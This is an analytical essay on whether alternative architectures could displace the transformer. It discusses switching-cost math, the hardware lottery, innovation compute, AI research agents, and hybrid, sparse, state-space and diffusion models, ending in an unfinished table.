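To see how these risks affect the choice of architecture, suppose a developer must choose between the incumbent and a challenger for its next flagship run. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, so a run with a gain of 2 performs as well as an incumbent run with twice the compute. Under the scaling law, each doubling of effective compute lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage, so it is reasonable to value every doubling equally. That means comparing the options by the expected logarithm of effective compute.

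Set the incumbent's effective compute to 1, which has a logarithm of 0. The challenger works with probability p and then multiplies effective compute by g. If it fails, effective compute falls by half, perhaps because the developer notices the problem halfway through and starts again with the old design. Switching is worthwhile if

p·ln(g) + (1 − p)·ln(1/2) > 0

which rearranges to

p > ln 2 / ln(2g)

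For a gain of 1.5, the developer needs a confidence of ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63%. For a gain of 10, it needs ln 2 / ln 20, or about 23%. The table adds two harsher cases. In one, failure leaves a quarter of the effective compute. In the other, failure halves it, and the developer uses 20% of its compute to switch whether or not the challenger works.

| Gain if the challenger works | Confidence needed if failure halves effective compute | If failure leaves a quarter | If failure halves it and switching costs 20% |
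|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 88% | 94% | Never worthwhile |
| 1.5 | 63% | 77% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 66% |
| 3 | 39% | 56% | 51% |
| 10 | 23% | 38% | 31% |

The probabilities and costs are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. A developer should try for a tenfold gain even if the attempt will probably fail, but should try for a 1.5-fold gain only if it will probably work. Switching costs widen this difference, because they raise the confidence a developer needs by 20 percentage points for a 1.5-fold gain and by only 8 for a tenfold gain.

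It is hard to be 63% confident of a small gain because, as the previous section described, claimed gains of less than a factor of two often shrink or disappear once someone tunes the baseline properly. The developer can raise its confidence with trial runs, which are usually worth the money. Suppose it puts the chance of a 1.5-fold gain at 50%. Switching at once would lower its typical effective compute (the exponential of the expected logarithm) by 13%. If it first ran a trial that used 5% of the compute and settled the question, and switched only after a success, its typical effective compute would rise by 16%. The developer therefore does better to test first, which delays the switch by as long as the trials take.

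The calculation covers only one flagship run, so it overstates the confidence needed to justify a switch. A successful architecture would also benefit later models, while a failure might harm only one generation. If a 1.5-fold gain lasted for three equally important generations, the required confidence would fall from 63% to 36%.

But a developer can often get most of the later benefit by waiting for somebody else to switch first. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn from published results, rumours and rivals' models, and skip expensive experiments. Their evidence is weak, because MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not. Developers still have an incentive to wait, and if every laboratory waits for a rival to prove a modest improvement, it may go unproven for a long time.

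### The hardware lottery

Some good designs never get a fair trial because they run badly on existing machines. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. One unsuitable tool can make a good idea look like a failure, because an idea needs several things to go right at once.

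Software can have the same effect as hardware. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in Lisp and Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that the long popularity of rule-based AI was partly due to these tools. Hardware could have a very large effect. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

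Chip economics tend to reinforce whichever architecture is already popular. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if its intended use lasted more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrated on operations that companies already used heavily. This made popular architectures even faster, so their rivals looked worse by comparison.

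*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI. It warns that chips optimized for transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. It gives no example of a better design that has lost out in this way. Such examples are hard to find because, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

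Developers are now committing to particular chips for years ahead. Anthropic's filing lists compute deals that Tom's Hardware totals at roughly $800 billion. Some run to 2036, and Anthropic can leave most of them only in limited circumstances. If a new architecture needed a different kind of chip, Anthropic would have to pay for those chips on top of the capacity it has already committed to.

This is a smaller problem for the current alternatives to the transformer than for more unusual designs. GPUs, TPUs and similar chips specialize in multiplying large matrices, and researchers have found ways to train linear-attention and state-space layers mostly with such multiplications. A network that needed many small, irregular steps, as capsule networks do, would face about the same difficulty as in 2019, or more likely a greater one.

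### Inventing an architecture costs less than proving it

The experiments needed to invent an architecture can take surprisingly little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it estimates the total compute used in the experiments reported in the original paper. The table gives some of these estimates.

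| Innovation | Year | Compute in the reported experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 2 × 10^21 |
| DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

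All the experiments in the transformer paper together used about 1/8,000 of the compute that OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute. Most of these were more efficient ways to carry out the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model but sometimes needed hundreds of chips at once.

Innovations are becoming more expensive. Among those that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing speed per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money. They may not have needed to, since people with larger clusters tend to run larger experiments.

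Barnett was mainly interested in compute caps, legal limits on how much computing power a researcher may use. He found that capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have blocked only about half of the innovations. Capping hardware at eight H100 GPUs, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, would also have blocked only about half. By his estimates, the first cap would have allowed the transformer and rotary position encoding but blocked the two DeepSeek designs and the Chinchilla scaling laws. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

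The result could be wrong in either direction. Researchers working under a cap would probably use smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner, so fewer innovations would be lost than he estimates. On the other hand, he counts only experiments reported in the original papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. His list also includes only successful innovations and misses any that companies developed and used only in their own closed models. A fixed cap would block more over time. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation with significant compute needs would take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s.

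The lack of large-scale tests contributes most to the delay. A group under a strict cap could have invented the transformer in 2017, but it could not have trained GPT-3 to show how well the transformer worked at large scale. Today, a university laboratory with a few dozen GPUs may well invent the next architecture, but it would then have to persuade a company with a hundred thousand times as much compute to test it properly.

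### Has the industry already done the scaling up?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a new paradigm would spread much faster than the transformer did. He attributes most of the transformer's five-year wait to scaling up, which the industry has already done. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, he says, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough compute to train a model as large as the human brain. But he expects laboratories to avoid that bet as long as larger language models keep improving. If scaling stopped working, he predicts, laboratories would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and then progress would resume at its old rate.

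He is right about the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute OpenAI uses grew 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. According to Epoch, one million H100s would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Flagship runs have grown since GPT-4, so fewer of today's would fit, but a laboratory no longer needs to build new data centres before it can test an idea at large scale.

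A lack of evidence delayed the transformer, as well as a shortage of chips. Much of the hardware existed in 2017, as the second section described, but developers had little reason to spend so much on predicting text until Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. Developers would need similar evidence for a new architecture, but they could probably get it in months instead of years, because the method is now routine and the budgets are available.

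The next switch might still take 15 to 18 months, if engineers can write the new software in the meantime. Three rounds of trials might take two months each, the flagship run six to nine months, and post-training and testing another three. These durations are guesses, and any serious failure would add to them. But even twice the total would be less than the transformer's five years.

Many of the transformer's accumulated improvements would also help a new architecture, which limits how much they would add to this delay. Of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, at least seven apply specifically to attention, including rotary position encoding, grouped-query attention and FlashAttention (a faster kernel). Most of the others would help any network that predicts tokens and runs on similar chips. They include methods for splitting text into tokens, removing duplicate data and dividing a training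 run among thousands of processors. A hybrid could keep the attention-specific improvements too, since it retains some attention layers.

Gundlach and colleagues' measurements show the value of refinements better than a count of innovations does. They found that the four components that distinguish a modern transformer from a 2017-style one together gave a 1.3- to 2.7-fold gain. If a challenger had to wait several years for equivalent refinements, its first version could be behind by a similar factor. That gap could completely hide a 1.5-fold advantage, but not a tenfold one.

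Labs' reluctance is a more serious problem for Alexander's argument, and he partly concedes it. His "few months of confusion" assumes that labs have alternatives ready. If they had ignored new paradigms while scaling still worked, they would have no kernels, scaling curves or tuned settings for them, and the 15 to 18 months would begin only when scaling failed. Labs are probably somewhere between these two cases, since a lab can refuse to risk its flagship run on a new architecture and still spend a few percent of its research budget on trials. Outsiders can't tell how many designs the leading labs have tested privately, or how large those tests were.

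Some developers do take the larger risk. MiniMax built a flagship model on a linear-attention hybrid and later went back to full attention, so the decision can be reversed, though doing so costs money.

Alexander's argument therefore works best for a design with an advantage so large that a laboratory would want to use it even with little evidence. With a gain of 10 or more, switching would still be worthwhile despite imperfect tuning and a high chance of failure, and the compute would be available. With a gain of 1.5, more chips would mostly make the trials faster. The argument also assumes that the new paradigm can use existing chips and training data. If it needed a different kind of processor, developing one would first take two or three years.

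### Can AI research agents shorten the search?

AI systems can now do much of the early work on a new architecture. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a set of language-model agents that propose new architectures, write the code, train the models and study the results before proposing more. ASI-Arch could write any linear-attention design, whereas older automated searches chose among options that people had listed in advance.

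It tested its designs in stages:

- It trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each on one billion tokens, and 1,350 of them beat the baseline, a linear-attention network called DeltaNet.
- The researchers retrained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters, and count 105 as better than the existing designs in their comparison.
- They trained the best five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

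The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours, which would cost only $30,000 to $60,000 at the $1.50 to $3 per hour that Denain and Wu assume for a comparable purpose.

The paper's original version, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, compared the results to a famous surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo. Sceptical readers objected to this language and asked whether the system had overfitted its own tests by using their scores to guide thousands of attempts. The later version has a plainer title and adds six tests that were not used in the search.

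The results on the new tests give the sceptics some support. The best design averaged 52.0% across all 14 accuracy tests, against 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a well-known state-space design. But it beat DeltaNet by 1.5 points on the tests used in the search and by only about 0.3 on the new ones. Scores on single tests also varied a lot. Gated DeltaNet, another baseline, scored 6.6 points lower than DeltaNet on one test of yes-or-no questions, which is enough on its own to lower a 14-test average by almost half a point. The results include no ordinary transformer, so they do not show whether any of the designs could compete with one.

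Xu and colleagues also report that the number of discoveries, which they defined as designs that beat a fixed standard, grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. They conclude that more compute reliably produces more breakthroughs, but the best design could improve very slowly even as more designs beat the standard. The strongest designs mostly combined known kinds of layer with adjustable switches between them, and a language model that classified the sources of the ideas traced about half to the human literature.

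Later systems have extended the method. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies it to training data and training algorithms as well as architecture. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Liu, An and colleagues used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and far fewer experiments. They gave 16 agents backgrounds in different disciplines, such as dynamical systems and Bayesian filtering. At each step, the system picked the agent with the best recent record, after adding a bonus for agents it had rarely tried. That agent made a proposal, two reviewer agents criticized it, and another agent wrote the code.

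After 80 such rounds with models of about 150 million parameters, the best design was Context-First DeltaNet. It starts from Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent linear-attention design that stores information in a matrix, and adds a second memory, which is a single vector. The researchers then trained both designs with 1.3 billion parameters and equal compute, and Context-First DeltaNet did better on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieving information from text.

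The comparison at the larger size is more convincing. The search picked its winner from up to 80 designs, while the baseline was a single design, so luck probably inflated the winner's lead at the smaller size. Retraining both at a new size removes much of that bias. All the designs used the same training settings, which came from earlier work on the baseline and may have favoured it at 1.3 billion parameters.

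Both searches looked for refinements within a narrow range of designs. Liu and colleagues fixed the depth, the width and the feed-forward layers, and rejected any design whose training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. ASI-Arch stopped any run that was more than twice as slow. Such limits are sensible on a small budget, but they subject the search to the hardware lottery by excluding designs that run too slowly on current chips. ASI-Arch's small runs used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual approximation, and the 2026 search may have used around 10^21. Both figures exceed Barnett's estimate for the transformer paper, but neither search found anything of comparable importance.

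Agents may help more with adoption than with invention. They can write and test kernels, search for settings and convert software to a new layer, all of which now delay a switch. They can't make a nine-month training run finish early. Suppose a switch takes 18 months, 12 of them spent waiting for training runs. If agents tripled the speed of the remaining work, the switch would still take 14 months. Agents also produce candidate designs much faster than anyone can test them at scale. ASI-Arch, for example, advanced only five of its 1,350 successful designs to the largest size.

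The laboratories expect much more. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently doubled about every month. But this measures effort, and agents could use ten times as many tokens to produce only slightly more research.

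Measures of results show no such acceleration so far. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests on one scale. That was about 16 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier. The index had already been rising by about 15 points a year, so overall progress has not doubled in speed by this measure, even though laboratories were also adding compute rapidly. The index lags behind research because a model released in September reflects decisions made many months before. Any acceleration from the heavy use of agents in late 2026 would first appear in the models of 2027.

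## How far have the transformer's present challengers got?

No challenger had replaced the transformer by December 2026, but developers had built parts of several into it. Some of the strongest open-weight models now use linear attention in most of their layers and full attention in the rest. In others, each token attends to only selected parts of the text. Language models with no attention remain small. Several bolder claims are based on tests that provide little evidence about large general-purpose models.

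Most of these designs aim to process long texts with fewer computing resources, not to lower the loss for a given amount of training compute. A compute-equivalent gain measured on short training texts can therefore leave out most of their value. A hybrid that trains no more efficiently than a transformer may still be worth adopting if it lets the same chips serve several times as many customers.

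### Mamba and the problem of exact recall

The best-known challenger without attention is Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023). Earlier state-space models did well on continuous signals such as audio but worse on text, because they updated their state the same way for every input. Mamba's update depends on the token, so the model can learn to keep a name and ignore a filler word. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters beat transformers of its size and matched ones twice as large.

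A larger comparison in 2024 was less favourable. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained a transformer, a Mamba model and one using its successor, Mamba-2, on the same data, each with 8 billion parameters. The two Mamba models, which have no attention, matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on those that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it.

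The cause is the fixed-size state. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives its size for linear attention: a unit that works with vectors of length d carries d² + d numbers forward. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token, or 2d numbers. The state therefore has room for as many numbers as ordinary attention stores for

(d² + d)/2d = (d + 1)/2 tokens

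With d = 128, a common choice, that is about 64 tokens. A text of a million tokens is more than 15,000 times as long. Many transformers share keys and values between several attention units, so they store less per token and the state is equivalent to a few times as many tokens, but it still doesn't grow with the text. It may hold a summary of a contract but not the exact wording of every clause. Better training can improve the choice of what to keep, but it can't make unlimited text fit.

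Newer linear-attention layers do use the space better. Plain linear attention only adds to its matrix S, so old entries interfere with new ones. The delta rule first looks up what S returns for the new key k, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value v:

new S = S + β·(v − S·k)·kᵀ

The number β sets how strongly the layer writes. If k has length 1 and β = 1, looking up k afterwards returns exactly v, so the new value has replaced the old one. The gated delta rule also shrinks S before each update, by an amount that depends on the token, which lets the layer discard old information.

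Researchers are still developing new recurrent layers, but even they now test them partly as components of a hybrid. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* compares a new recurrent design with Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet-2, both from 2026. It tests each design alone and in a hybrid that has one layer of attention to the last 2,048 tokens for every five recurrent layers.

### How a hybrid recovers recall

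A few full-attention layers can restore exact recall because every layer reads from and adds to the same running vector for each token. Suppose a model has to repeat a phone number from page 3 of a long document. A single full-attention layer can compare the current query with the stored keys of all earlier tokens, find the number and add it to the running vector. All later layers can use it, including those with only a fixed-size state, so the lookup only has to succeed in one layer.

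Questions that require several lookups are harder when each lookup depends on the previous one. For example, the model might have to find a name, use it to find a company, and then use the company to find a date. Doing this in a single pass through the network takes several attention layers in a row, so a hybrid with very few attention layers might pass simple retrieval tests and still fail at longer chains of reasoning.

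Waleffe and colleagues also tested a hybrid that used attention in only 7% of its layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. This was a first win for a challenger trained on the same data as the transformer.

Developers also have to decide where to put the attention layers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes this as choosing which of a model's layers keep full attention. There are about 70 billion ways to choose 12 layers out of 48, and most developers repeat a fixed pattern.

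The table shows how much attention some large hybrids keep. It counts only layers that move information between tokens, not feed-forward or expert layers. Qwen is Alibaba's model family, and Ring comes from Ant Group.

| Model | Year | Cheaper layer | Share of layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 2024 | Mamba | 1 in 8 |
| MiniMax-01 | 2025 | Lightning attention (linear) | 1 in 8 |
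| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | 2025 | Lightning attention | 1 in 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | Mamba-2 | 6 of 29 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 15 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Linear attention | 24 of 93 |

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the layer counts for Nemotron 3 Nano, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives those for Qwen3.5. Attention's share of layers roughly doubled across these six models, whereas it should have fallen as the other layers improved if attention were being phased out. The sample is small and includes designs that differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that developers are close to dropping attention.

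### What hybrids gain

The saving from a hybrid grows with the length of the text, up to a limit. Let x be the compute for attention's comparisons divided by the rest of the transformer's compute, which is n/(12d) by Kaplan and colleagues' count, with n tokens and a model of width d. If a quarter of the layers keep full attention and we ignore the small cost of updating the state, the transformer needs

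(1 + x)/(1 + x/4)

times as much compute as the hybrid. In a model of width 4,096, this is about 1.6 at 49,000 tokens and 3.5 at a million. It can never exceed 4. The store of keys and values also shrinks to a quarter, which matters more when many customers share a chip.

By this calculation, a hybrid's efficiency advantage over the transformer stops growing in very long contexts but does not shrink. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues argue in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that it does shrink. They are right that the remaining attention layers still make compute grow quadratically with context length. They work for Subquadratic, which sells an alternative.

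Developers often report larger gains than this because they combine several changes. Alibaba reported in September 2025 that Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, matched its older 32-billion-parameter transformer for less than a tenth of the training cost. But Qwen3-Next activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, so its mixture of experts accounts for much of the saving. Nvidia reported that Nemotron 3 Nano generates text up to 3.3 times as fast as open models of similar size. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), most of the model alternates between expert layers and Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers to move information precisely between any two tokens. Nvidia has kept this basic design in *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026).

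Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, made a cleaner comparison in October 2025. It trained Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, and a full-attention model with the same recipe. The hybrid scored higher and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot's fitted scaling curves implied a compute-equivalent gain of only about 1.16 in training, which could easily disappear with a better-tuned baseline, as the section on tuning showed. The speed advantage is less doubtful because it follows more directly from the design.

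*Every Attention Matters* (2025), from a team at Ant Group, also compared scaling curves. The team's hybrids had a lower loss than pure transformers at every training budget tested, and a ratio of seven linear layers to one attention layer worked well at the larger budgets. The team also says that hybrids match or beat full attention at retrieving information from long texts, but it supports this by citing an earlier paper on MiniMax-01, a hybrid whose developer was about to abandon the approach.

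### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

In January 2025 the Chinese developer MiniMax released MiniMax-01, which at 456 billion parameters was one of the largest hybrids at that point. In October it released M2, which used full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax's head of pretraining explained this choice a few days later (Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*).

The main reason was a weakness that standard tests had missed. Small hybrids, and then MiniMax-01, appeared to match full attention on the usual tests of knowledge, mathematics and long documents. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several pieces of information. The team developed new measurements for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun did not know whether those measurements would predict performance in a larger model, or whether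 other weaknesses remained. Harder tasks also need far more compute before a difference can be distinguished from noise.

Software was another reason. Many linear-attention layers spend most of their time moving data, even during training, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. They are also more sensitive to low numerical precision, and MiniMax had serious precision problems when it trained its earlier reasoning model, M1, with reinforcement learning.

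Two common ways to make running a model cheaper are harder with a recurrent layer, because its state has a fixed size. A transformer can store the keys and values for instructions that begin many conversations and reuse them up to any token, while a recurrent layer can restart only from points where the software saved a copy of its state. The same problem arises in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. A transformer can delete the entries for rejected tokens, but a recurrent layer must return to an earlier state. Sun thought these problems could be solved. In theory, linear attention starts to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, and better software would bring actual performance closer to that.

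*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (May 2026) gave more detail. MiniMax had tried replacing some of M2's full attention with sliding windows, in which each token attends only to recent tokens. The table shows some of the results. The last three rows show results after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Retrieving several facts from 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
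| Retrieving several facts from 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a rare language into English with reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecom (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

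The losses on long texts are large and consistent, but the results for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are less clear. The two customer-service tests gave opposite results, and full attention led by only about two points on average across all seven agent tests.

These results concern sliding windows, not linear attention. The evidence on the linear hybrid is MiniMax's description of what went wrong. The team also added the windows to a model that had already begun training with full attention. Sun suspects that important retrieval patterns form early and that later training can barely change them, so a model trained with windows from the start might do better.

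Xiaomi's experience fits this explanation. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the company reports that a hybrid with sliding windows matched or beat full attention, and it credits a small addition called an attention sink. Attention weights normally have to sum to one, so a token must draw on something in its window even when nothing there is useful. The sink adds a learned constant to the total by which the weights are divided, so the weights on real tokens can sum to nearly zero. Sun says that missing sinks did not cause MiniMax's problem. The timing of the change is therefore a plausible explanation for the different results, though the companies also used different data and models.

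*Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), by a developer of hybrids, objects that MiniMax did not say efficient attention had failed, though many readers took its decision as proof of this. Sun's post supports the objection, concluding that attention that needs less computation will matter more as texts get longer and the growth of computing power slows. In May 2026 MiniMax previewed a sparse-attention mechanism that many readers linked to its next model, M3. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's claim that, with a million tokens of context, reading the prompt would be 9.7 times as fast and generating text 15.6 times as fast.

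MiniMax abandoned its linear hybrid while Moonshot AI scaled one up, and either of two design differences could explain why. MiniMax-01 kept full attention in one layer in eight, while Kimi K3 keeps it in about one in four. MiniMax-01's lightning attention also lacks the delta rule's ability to overwrite old entries. To find out whether these differences matter, someone would have to train both designs at large scale and test them on long chains of reasoning. Loss curves such as Ant Group's can't settle the question, because MiniMax's problem did not show up even on much more demanding tests.

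### Sparse attention at DeepSeek

Sparse attention keeps every token's key and value but uses only some of them for each new token. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, described a version with learned selection in February 2025 and put a different one, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, into its model V3.2-Exp that September. It works in four steps:

1. A small extra network, the indexer, computes a few short query vectors for the current token and one short key for every earlier token.
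2. It gives each earlier token a score. It multiplies each query by the key, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest using learned weights.
3. It keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. The main attention layer compares the current token with those 2,048 only, and averages their values as usual.

With 128,000 tokens of text, a token in full attention attends to about 64,000 others on average, so the main layer does about a thirtieth as much work as full attention. Unlike a linear-attention layer, it can still retrieve any individual token exactly if the indexer selects that token.

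DeepSeek added this mechanism to a transformer it had already trained. It first froze the main model and trained the indexer to imitate full attention's weights, which took only about 2 billion tokens. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on a further 944 billion tokens so that it could adapt to attending to fewer tokens. A developer can therefore adopt sparse attention without risking a new flagship training run.

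Compute still grows quadratically with the length of the text, because the indexer must score every pair of tokens. Each score takes little compute, but Ramirez and colleagues calculate that beyond about 52,000 tokens the indexer uses more than the main layer's attention to the selected tokens. DeepSeek's V4, released in 2026, reduces the indexer's compute by compressing the text first. Some of its layers select from compressed entries, and others compress distant text much more heavily and attend to all of it. If each entry stands for m tokens, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of m, but doubling the text still quadruples that number.

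Sparse attention reached very large models about seven months after DeepSeek's first paper on it. Z.ai, a competitor, adopted DeepSeek's mechanism for GLM-5 in early 2026. That adoption is stronger evidence of the mechanism's value than DeepSeek's own results, because Z.ai had to commit its own compute to it.

### SubQ

Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, says it has removed the remaining quadratic computation. In May 2026 it announced SubQ, which its chief executive called the first fully subquadratic language model (Dangel (2026), in *Introducing SubQ*). At launch, the company claimed a context of 12 million tokens and attention 52 times as fast as full attention at a million tokens, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. Like DeepSeek's mechanism, SubQ's attention selects tokens by their content, but the company says the compute needed for selection grows only linearly with context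 length.

In June Subquadratic published more results and conceded in *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) that the model began as "an existing open-weight frontier model". The company had replaced the attention layers and continued training on about a trillion tokens. Its chief technology officer said it started from an existing model because of its funding and stage of development, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*.

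Much of SubQ's knowledge and reasoning ability came from another developer's training run, which probably used ordinary attention. The results may therefore show that the new layers can preserve those abilities, but not that a model could acquire them with such layers from the start. The most informative comparison would be with the same open-weight model before the change, but the company's main table compares SubQ with models from OpenAI and Anthropic instead.

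Outside tests support part of the claim about speed. Appen, a firm that evaluates AI models, had access to the code for the attention layer and found the layer 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 at a million tokens. FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023 and faster versions exist for newer chips, but they would not close most of that gap. Appen tested the model's abilities without access to its weights or training data, and Clubic reports that these tests went only up to two million tokens. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the public evidence did not yet justify the claim to have solved quadratic attention.

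The latest model, Savant, came out on 2 December 2026 with a context of 4 million tokens, a third of the figure announced in May. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Savant takes 10.3 seconds to begin answering a prompt of a million tokens and 45 seconds for four million. Four times as much text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas quadratic growth would make it take nearly 16 times as long. On a test of reasoning across several documents, Savant scored 84.5% against 82.2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. It scored lower than Sonnet on software engineering (66.4% against 71.0%) and on financial tasks (52.2% against 64.8%).

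If these figures hold up, SubQ is a useful product for long documents. But so far they come only from the company, and they do not compare SubQ with a transformer trained on the same data and compute. The company stresses in its announcement that developers can train with this kind of attention from the beginning, which does not show that it has trained a large model that way. SubQ has not yet been shown to reach any of the three milestones.

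### BDH-CQ, looped models and diffusion

Pathway, a company in Palo Alto, makes a broader claim about replacing the transformer. Its model BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters and solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a program must infer a visual rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved 29.5% of the 400 public test puzzles, with two attempts at each, at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting, scored 34.2% and, after a price cut, cost about 11 times as much.

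BDH-CQ first reads the examples and updates a fixed-size memory, much as linear attention does. It then repeatedly applies the same computation to an internal state and produces only the final answer. A typical reasoning model instead writes out its intermediate steps as text, which takes a full pass through the network for every token.

The cost comparison is between a specialist and a generalist, since Pathway trained BDH-CQ on puzzles of this kind, while the OpenAI model can also write code and answer questions. Small specialists had done well on these puzzles before. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45% in 2025 with only 7 million parameters, although, unlike BDH-CQ, it trained on the examples from the test puzzles. BDH-CQ also has sharp limits. It could sort up to five bars by length almost perfectly, but when it had to sort eight bars after seeing examples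 with two to four, it got only 1 of 24 answers right.

The checks were not fully independent either. The outside auditors who reproduced the score are co-authors of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the transformer paper, also replicated the score, but Pathway (2026) lists him among its investors and advisers. The same announcement mentions early experiments in which the design follows "Transformer-like scaling laws" from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but gives no curves or losses. Curves and losses would matter far more than the puzzle score, because they could show whether the design competes with a transformer as a language model.

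Looped language models also repeat computation, by running each token through the same ordinary transformer layers several times. They date back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, and a team led by ByteDance released Ouro, with up to 2.6 billion. Ouro's developers reported that it matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. But Ouro runs its layers four times, so each token takes about as much compute as in an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. It therefore mainly saves memory.

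Diffusion language models change how a model generates text more than how its layers work, and the network is usually still a transformer. In the most common version, the network learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. To generate text, it starts with a passage of blanks, fills them all in, keeps the most probable guesses and redoes the rest, so it can produce many tokens per step. Researchers described the approach for text in 2021. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, followed in February 2025. By the end of that year, Ant Group had released a version with 100 billion parameters, made by converting an existing ordinary language model.

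The main weakness of diffusion models has been training efficiency. In 2024 Shen Nie and colleagues found that their loss fell about as steeply with compute as an ordinary model's, but that they needed roughly 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the loss keeps falling equally steeply for both, larger runs would not close that gap. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models can outperform ordinary ones when training must reuse a limited amount of text many times, so they may become more attractive if developers run short of new text.

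### Replacement or absorption?

The table gives each challenger's dates and the furthest milestone supported by good evidence. "Largest runs" refers only to models with published architectures.

| Challenger | First paper | First large model | Latest state | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
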